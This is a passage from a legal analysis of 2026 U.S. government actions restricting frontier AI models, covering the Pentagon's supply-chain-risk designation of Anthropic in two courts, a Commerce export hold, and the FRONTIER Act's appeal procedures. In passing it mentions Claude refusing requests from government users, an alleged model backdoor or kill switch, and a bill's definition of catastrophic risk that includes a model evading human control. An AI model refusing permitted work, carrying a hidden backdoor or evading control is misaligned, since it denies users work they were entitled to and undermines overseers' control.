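Legion's broadest argument was that Congress had not clearly given the executive branch such an important power over AI. The argument was well timed, because the Supreme Court had held in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that a majority of the justices remain willing to use the major questions doctrine but disagree about when it applies.

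Several facts favored Legion. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's account. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order was a restriction on foreigners, but it had taken the models away from Americans as well. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a wider trend of presidents citing national security to reshape the domestic economy.

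The government had two good answers to the major questions argument. Congress wrote the export statute to control emerging technologies, so restricting a frontier AI model fits that statute much better than imposing tariffs fit IEEPA. And Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in a 2025 concurrence that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases.

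The APA exemption creates a further problem. An unclear statute counts against the government under the major questions doctrine, but against the challenger in an ultra vires claim. A judge would have had to decide which rule took priority. If the ultra vires rule had prevailed, Legion's main argument would have been much weaker.

#### How the suit ended

Legion told the court that its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential," and that no one could regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. As alleged, that harm met the *Wisconsin Gas* test, but the order left Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models available. The government would have asked why Legion could not use them for a few weeks.

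It never had to make that argument in court. Commerce withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued, which probably made the case moot, and Legion dropped the suit. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

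No court decided that question, and none decided whether remote access is an export, whether one letter can cover every foreign national, whether the exemption blocked Legion's APA claim, or whether the First Amendment protects access to a model. Commerce could therefore send another developer a similar letter on the same legal theory.

### When the government only asks

The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, but by request rather than by order. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models," but the executive order does not define that term. It leaves the threshold to a classified testing process, so a developer that disagreed with its model's classification might not be able to see the standard.

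OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" that GPT-5.6 was launching in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on." Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the decision as made under pressure from the administration.

#### Whether a request can be coercion

A developer has little to appeal under the APA here, but a First Amendment claim does not require a final order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of pressuring insurers after a school shooting in Florida to stop doing business with it. She allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

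The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The threat does not have to be explicit. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that asked book distributors for their "cooperation," even though the commission could not punish them itself.

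OpenAI could have made a respectable case on some of these points. The government had shown two weeks earlier that it could take a rival's models off the market, and Altman made clear he had wanted a full launch. But no official is publicly known to have threatened OpenAI, and Altman said the company was working with the government to reach general availability.

The bigger difficulty is that Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its political advocacy. A request to delay a model because it might help hackers has a different purpose, and a court might not see it as an attack on speech. *Vullo* would fit much better if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers, or held the model back because its developer had criticized them. The Court also decided *Vullo* at an early stage, when it had to assume the allegations were true. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was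 immune from damages, but that immunity would not protect officials from an injunction, which is what a developer would want.

#### The unpublished framework

A developer outside the program would struggle even to find out what the government expects. On August 3 an official told reporters that the administration had finished its framework for the voluntary reviews. The official declined to describe it, adding that the framework's being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text and its legal basis on August 7, then sued on September 1.

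On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. The government listed only one record of the program's legal authority, a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

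The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. This looks inconsistent, because the official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials can classify a document later, but a judge may want to know when and why they did. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's reasons as of November 6. By October 30, Protect Democracy had waited 84 days, seven times the 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and the government's "green light."

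The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, may interest a future plaintiff more. The government describes them as emails, and one letter from Commerce, that tell AI companies which trusted partners it has cleared for early access to a covered model. A message that clears some customers and leaves out others looks more like an official decision than a general request to wait. To challenge it under the APA, a developer or an excluded customer would still have to show that the message had legal consequences. That would be difficult if the developer remained free to ignore the list.

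Companies in the program are better placed than these records suggest, because the government has shared the framework with some of them, according to Protect Democracy. They can at least ask the government to put any request in writing and to state its legal basis, reasons and end date. Refusing a request might provoke a formal order. An order would normally be easier to challenge than a request, but that advantage would be much smaller if it came as another "is informed" letter.

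## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in two courts

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but it was already in court over an earlier one. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk and excluded its Claude models from military systems. The dispute is about government purchasing, and neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could release a model to the public. But it is the fullest judicial test so far of a government finding that an AI model endangers national security, and the two courts reached opposite results.

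The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

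Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon gave its written reasons later, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Under Secretary Emil Michael, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

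### Two statutes and two courts

On March 3, Hegseth made a formal determination under two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern that the global information technology supply chain left the military open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The laws differ in ways that turned out to be important, but both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

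| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The section requires notice to Congress but none to the supplier | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action |
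| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Congress set up the D.C. Circuit route in 41 U.S.C. § 1327. Judge Gregory Katsas explains in the court's opinion, available from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that a supplier has 60 days from the notice to file a petition, and that the section bars every other kind of judicial review. The court can set an exclusion aside on grounds much like those in the APA, including a lack of substantial support in the record. The government may show classified material to the judges alone.

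Section 3252 has no such arrangement, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in its home district under the APA and the Constitution. It also challenged Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on its business with contractors in that court. It filed both cases on March 9.

### Two hundred days

| Days from filing | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (March 11) | | Anthropic asks for a stay |
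| 17 (March 26) | Preliminary injunction | |
| 30 (April 8) | | Stay refused, faster schedule granted |
| 71 (May 19) | | Argument |
| 143 (July 30) | Hearing on final judgment | |
| 171 (August 27) | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 200 (September 25) | | Petitions denied, 2–1 |
| 218 (October 13) | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin's injunction in California blocked all the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

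The D.C. Circuit took longer to rule on interim relief, and denied it. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had offered evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. They weighed that risk against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. As in the Navy sonar case, the military's needs outweighed the harm.

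The court heard the case quickly, but the Pentagon's internal review then delayed it. Anthropic had asked Hegseth to reconsider, and he refused on June 3, two weeks after oral argument. According to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, the company filed a second, "protective" petition against that refusal. The court joined the two cases and accepted further briefs until August 3. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would not have requested the extra briefs.

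Even with that detour, the ruling took 200 days, less than 40% of the D.C. Circuit's median for agency cases. That was still too slow to keep Claude in place, because in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had given staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline passed about three weeks before the ruling.

### The ruling in California

Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on its free-speech, due process and APA claims. She rejected its ultra vires claim against the President's directive and ruled for a few agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

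On its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show under the Ninth Circuit's test that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. If it did, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

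The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the Pentagon's lawyers had said they still worried that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the terms would not have prevented its exclusion. Second, the restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. During those two years, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

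The continuing negotiations were harder to interpret. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here." The government said that officials who wanted to punish speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin concluded that they were pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time. The email fits her reading better than it fits the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was hostile, but it also supports the view that officials cared about the contract at least as much as about the criticism.

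The section 3252 letter took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled the company to notice and a hearing before the designation, because it threatened a constitutionally protected interest and the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping them. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors under the statute, which Lin held were not harmless.

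The designation was also arbitrary and capricious because it lacked a reasoned explanation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, perhaps through a backdoor, but the record contained no explanation of how it could do so.

Anthropic gave unanswered evidence that once it hands over a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. An improved version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The record contained no explanation of why that testing would miss a hidden bias or a gradual change in behavior, and no mention of any less intrusive measure that officials had considered.

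By the end of the case, the government had largely abandoned the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Huamani, its lawyers argued at one hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. That argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors. The government still claimed that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular, but Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's criticism.

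### The ruling in the D.C. Circuit

Four weeks later, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713. The majority said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticizes the ruling.

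The majority first decided what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas disagreed, based on the statute's wording. He took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word required a bad motive. He wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

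This reading made the Pentagon's factual case much easier. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. If training counts as manipulating a product and a refusal counts as denying its function, the company had admitted most of what the Pentagon needed to prove.

#### The evidence the majority accepted

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. It relied on the restrictions built into Claude, the fact that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic's executives had reportedly asked a contractor about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's view that this raised "material doubts"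 about whether the company would cause its software to stop working.

Lin had discussed similar evidence and given it little weight. The refusals she described were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to how it had used Claude in the military operation. For the D.C. Circuit, it was enough that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, even without proof that Anthropic had interfered with anything.

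#### Predictions about an opaque model

At the argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas returned to this concern in the opinion, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

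Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch." The majority did not dispute this, but it saw the risk in future models. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

That is a fair point about technology that developers replace every few months. It does not fully account for the Pentagon's testing of each version before use, which stood out in the California case. Hegseth could reasonably have worried that a test might miss a rare refusal in an unusual situation. But if no test can settle whether a model will behave as required, the same doubt applies to any company the Pentagon chooses in Anthropic's place.

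The majority also accepted that less intrusive measures would be inadequate. Hegseth could make a "clean break," in Katsas's words, and avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude separately.

#### Notice and free speech

The 2018 act normally entitles a supplier to respond before an exclusion, but Hegseth had invoked urgency. According to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic received his notice on March 4 and the determination behind it on March 19. It then responded, and he refused to reconsider. The majority held that any error was now harmless because Hegseth had heard the company's case and rejected it. It also held that the Constitution allowed the government to act first and hold a hearing afterwards when it had to move quickly.

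On free speech, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had nonetheless awarded it a $200 million contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally rejected a contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

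#### Judge Henderson's dissent

At oral argument, Henderson had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach." Her dissent focused on the statute and did not reach the constitutional claims. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words beside it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She read these words together, and in light of the act's history, as describing subversive acts carried out by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

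She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a company willing and able to enforce its contract would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the same designation.

Henderson has the better argument about the list of words, since three of the four verbs suggest hostile conduct and people wouldn't call an advertised limit on a product sabotage. The majority's strongest point is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 act, where the older law said "an adversary." That change must mean something, but it could mean only that Congress wanted to cover criminals and dishonest insiders as well as foreign enemies, which would also fit Henderson's reading.

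### Why the courts disagreed

Differences between the two statutes explain much of the disagreement. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That definition requires an adversary who might subvert a system, so the government needs some evidence of hostility. The other statute covers any person who might limit what a product does, so the supplier's published terms may be sufficient evidence.

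The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a ban on Anthropic across the whole government and an order that contractors stop dealing with the company even on civilian work. Section 3252 authorized neither, which made the measures look more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Unlike Lin's, its record included Anthropic's response and Hegseth's refusal to reconsider.

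Neither explanation fully accounts for the courts' different conclusions on free speech. Both courts applied the First Amendment to nearly the same events. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's speech for years until the company rejected a term, while Lin noted that it had tolerated the terms for years until Anthropic publicly criticized the Pentagon. Anthropic made its final refusal in a public statement, so the dates alone cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the exclusion.

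The courts disagreed partly because Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, while the majority in Washington required Anthropic to prove causation. They also differed in how far they trusted officials. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she compared its stated fear with its conduct. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a risk. In April, agencies were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The majority in Washington asked mainly whether the Pentagon's reasons had support, and did not treat the angry posts as a sign that those reasons were false.

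Politics is a less complete explanation. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson to the D.C. Circuit.

Deference thus mattered most where the evidence supported two explanations. The statute's main effect was on how much evidence the government needed.

### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also cited the conflict with Lin's ruling.

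Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to step in, but they are a weak basis for a forecast without a count of the similar petitions it denied.

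The petition for rehearing was still pending on November 20, when Morse's article appeared. It postpones the deadline for going to the Supreme Court, so Anthropic can wait for the court's decision. Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 act stays in force in the meantime.

Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight Lin's August judgment in the California case, but as of early December it was unclear whether the government had appealed. Its earlier appeal of the preliminary injunction may no longer matter, because a final judgment normally replaces such an injunction.

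### What carries over to a release hold

If the government refuses to buy a model, the developer can still sell it to others. A release hold prevents those sales, so some of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would not apply to one. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. An agency that stops a company from selling to the public has no such contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she treated the measures against Anthropic as an exercise of the government's power to govern, not of its rights as a customer. Her analysis is therefore closer to the case of a release hold.

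The cases are less useful on technical safety findings because the government did not claim to have measured a dangerous capability in Claude, and neither court had to judge a benchmark or a simulated attack. The dispute was over whether the company might restrict its model too much. An agency with test results would have better evidence than Michael's four pages, but the developer would also have something specific to challenge.

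The majority's treatment of uncertainty could carry over more easily to release holds. If a statute allowed a hold whenever there was a "risk that any person may misuse" a model, an agency could argue, as the Pentagon did, that nobody can predict how such a system will behave. A court that followed Katsas might find that sufficient. A developer would ask, as Lin did, what makes this model riskier than the ones already on sale.

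An agency could also follow the sequence that the D.C. Circuit accepted by imposing a hold at once, explaining it two weeks later, and then rejecting the developer's objections. A court might then treat the lack of earlier notice as harmless. The developer should therefore put its best evidence into the internal response, because with a weak one it could lose both the appeal and the procedural claim.

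Lin's injunction came early enough to interrupt a 30-day hold, while the D.C. Circuit's refusal came on the thirtieth day, when such a hold would have been ending. Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seldom apply to a release hold, because a public release seldom affects a military operation under way. But the court's description of Anthropic's losses as "relatively contained" would worry any developer whose main injury is lost business.

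A developer may also win in one court and remain under the same restriction. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under section 4713. If a government based a hold on two statutes, either could sustain it, and the developer might have to challenge each in a different court.

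## Appeal rights in proposed legislation

The government restricted Anthropic's models under export and purchasing laws that predate frontier AI. Members of Congress have also proposed laws aimed at dangerous models. The most detailed appeal rights are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925) that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors. Obernolte promised it would give developers "clear rules of the road," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's appeal rules are clear about most dates but much less so about what a court could do.

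The bill is a long way from becoming law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no action since the House had referred the bill to two committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee consider the bill that month. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will die and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

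### What the Commerce Secretary could order

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending."

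After *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret this definition without deferring to the department. The bill counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available," which seems to favor Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model," so the government could reply that help from a rival's model does not count as publicly available.

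The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, with its factual basis and main reasons, and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on current facts. Every order must include the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The bill does not require approval before a release, so the developer could proceed with the release as soon as the order ended.

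Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The bill sets no time limit for this step. A developer that withholds its model while it responds could lose weeks before the 45 days begin.

If the department has published testing methods, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding for a final order. A developer would then have a good argument whenever officials departed from their own methods. But the bill does not require the department to publish any, so the Secretary could prevent that argument by publishing none.

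### The hearing

A developer has 10 days from receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The developer is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on.

This right has no exception for classified material, although other parts of section 8 allow redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress. A developer could argue that Congress left the exception out on purpose. The department would probably refuse to show classified test results to people without security clearances, and the developer could seldom get a judge to rule on this while the provisional order was in effect.

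The Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence supports the order." The bill does not define adequate evidence, but federal contracting rules use the same phrase for temporarily suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the phrase means the same here, the Secretary could win without showing that a catastrophe was more likely than not. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this the burden of "justifying the order," which makes it sound heavier than it may be.

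The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer, but the bill makes the Secretary responsible for the decision, so the official who issued the order also decides whether it was right. In the aviation and pipeline systems, such disputes go to an administrative law judge. The bill gives the developer no right to a new test. The developer can demand a hearing only on a provisional order. For a final order or a renewal, it can only ask the Secretary to lift the order.

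### A calendar for the developer

Day 0 in the table is the day the developer receives the provisional order. The dates are the latest the bill allows, though the Secretary could act sooner.

| | Applies on day 1 | Applies on day 10 | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision due | Day 31 | Day 40 | No hearing |
| Earliest final order | After the decision | After the decision | Day 11 |
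| Latest final order | Day 38 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Court schedule due, if the developer sues on the day of the latest final order | Day 48 | Day 55 | Day 55 |
| That final order ends, unless renewed | Day 128 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

A developer that applies on day 10 should have a decision by day 40. If the Secretary still wants to restrict the model, they must issue a final order by day 45, when the provisional order expires. The developer can then sue.

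Applying on day 1 saves a developer a week. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, so a decision on day 31 leaves the Secretary until day 38 to issue a final order. Waiting until day 8 or later saves no time, because the order would lapse on day 45 anyway. A developer may not have much evidence on day 1, but the bill does not require the application to contain its full case.

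Applying for a hearing on day 1 is the better choice for a developer in nearly every case. A developer that skips the hearing could reach court sooner, because the Secretary may issue a final order as early as day 11, but the Secretary could also wait until day 45. The developer would also give up its right to see the evidence and the only proceeding in which the Secretary has the burden of proof. It could probably still sue, since the bill does not make the hearing a condition of going to court, but the judge would be reviewing a record that contained little of the developer's evidence.

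### Forty-five days almost without a court

Under the bill, a provisional order is not final agency action, and no court may review or suspend it until a final order is issued. The summary from Trahan's office mentions judicial review but leaves out this restriction. A developer that defied the order to force a court case would risk civil penalties of up to $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison for a willful violation.

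The only exception is for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. The Supreme Court allowed similar claims in *Axon*, but they would seldom help a developer because the President can already remove the Secretary at will. A developer could also argue that all of section 8 violates the First Amendment, but a court would have to accept that releasing a model is speech.

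It is less clear whether the exception covers a valid law that officials use for an unconstitutional purpose. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California by proving the officials' motives, without having to show that the statute was invalid. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with similar evidence might have to wait until day 45. A judge might still hear the claim, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has shut out constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit heard Ralls's due process claim despite a statutory bar on reviewing the President's decision, but the FRONTIER Act's bar is more explicit and lists its own exceptions.

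If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a claim that the order was arbitrary may never reach a court. An order as short as the 18-day restriction on Fable 5 could lapse this way. A customer such as Legion would have even less recourse, because only the developer can ask for a hearing.

The Secretary might also be able to issue provisional orders back to back, and two in a row would last 90 days. The bill forbids a second order against the same or substantially similar conduct unless it rests on "materially different" facts. Model testers constantly produce new results, so a Secretary could often claim to meet that condition.

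A developer could try to challenge the second order under subsection (l), which allows a suit over a restriction that does not follow section 8. A judge would probably dismiss the suit, because the ban on early review exempts only constitutional claims. Congress could fix this by letting the court immediately decide one question, whether the facts have changed.

### Lapse in place of a delay suit

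The bill is much better for developers when officials fail to decide. If a developer has applied for a hearing, the Secretary must decide the application before issuing a final order. If the Secretary does nothing, the provisional order ends on day 45, and the developer does not need to sue over the delay. Unlike the pipeline agency, the Secretary cannot extend the order by finding in writing that the danger continues.

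The same rule limits final orders, which end after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The rule does not guarantee a careful decision, because an official who is running out of time may sign a weak finding rather than allow the release of a possibly dangerous model.

A developer can ask the Secretary at any time to rescind an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Missing this deadline has no such consequence, so the order stays in force and the developer may still need a delay suit.

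A request for rescission could still be useful early on. A developer that files one on day 1, with its application for a hearing, should get a written answer by day 15, about two weeks before the hearing decision is due. However, the Secretary has no stated burden of proof on such a request, and can quickly reject a later one against the same order if it offers nothing new. A developer should therefore wait to file until it can point to a specific fix or a clear error.

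### What a court could do about a final order

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. A company based in San Francisco could no longer sue in California, where Anthropic won most of its claims against the Pentagon. The district court must expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent" and set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in effect during the suit unless the judge suspends it.

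The burden also shifts from the Secretary, who has to show adequate evidence at the hearing, to the developer, who has to show in court that the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

#### Suspending the order before judgment

The bill lets the district court "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order "only if the court determines" that the order fails this test. Ordinarily, a judge can grant interim relief to a plaintiff that will probably win and that meets the other requirements, such as irreparable harm. The government would argue that "determines" means the judge must first conclude that the order is unlawful. On that reading, the developer could not get a stay until it had effectively won the case.

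The developer could reasonably reply that the bill lists staying an order separately from setting it aside, which would serve little purpose if both required a final ruling. The developer could also cite *Nken v. Holder*, in which the Supreme Court refused to apply a strict statutory limit on injunctions to a stay of deportation, partly because judges would otherwise have to decide the whole case before pausing the order. But that limit did not mention stays, and the FRONTIER Act does. A court could rule for either side. Adding the words "is likely to find" to the bill would resolve the question in the developer's favor.

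#### A refusal to rescind

The bill does not mention court review of the Secretary's refusal to rescind an order. The developer could point out that the Secretary "shall" rescind an order once its conditions are satisfied or the risk has passed, and must explain any refusal in writing. Courts can normally review such a decision under the APA. The government would answer that the bill expressly treats a renewal, but not a refusal to rescind, as a final order for purposes of review.

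The developer probably has the better argument if it wants a final order lifted. The ban on early review would probably defeat a suit to lift a provisional order, since a ruling for the developer would end an order that courts may not yet review.

#### Ninety days to get a judgment

If the Secretary issues a final order on day 45 and the developer sues the same day, the court must set a schedule by day 55. That leaves 80 days before the order ends on day 135. A judge working only from the department's records could rule in that time, but the bill does not require a ruling by then. Judge Lin took 171 days to reach a final judgment in Anthropic's case, which involved more claims. At that pace, a developer that sued on day 45 would get a ruling on day 216, near the end of the order's first renewal.

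If the Secretary renews the order, the dispute continues, and the developer can challenge the renewal as a new final order. But the Secretary may have based the renewal on new tests, so the developer might have to rewrite much of its case. If the Secretary instead lets the first order expire, the case may become moot. An appeal would take even longer, so the uncertainty over interim relief is the most serious problem in this part of the bill.

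### Closing the export control route

Subsection (l) would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if officials issued it for that reason. The developer could sue immediately, without having to overcome the exemption of export controls from the APA.

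Officials could get around this by citing a different reason, such as a danger below the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, or a wish to keep American technology from foreign rivals. Export controls would then work as they do now. The developer would have to prove that the real reason was an imminent catastrophe, and a letter without details would make that hard.

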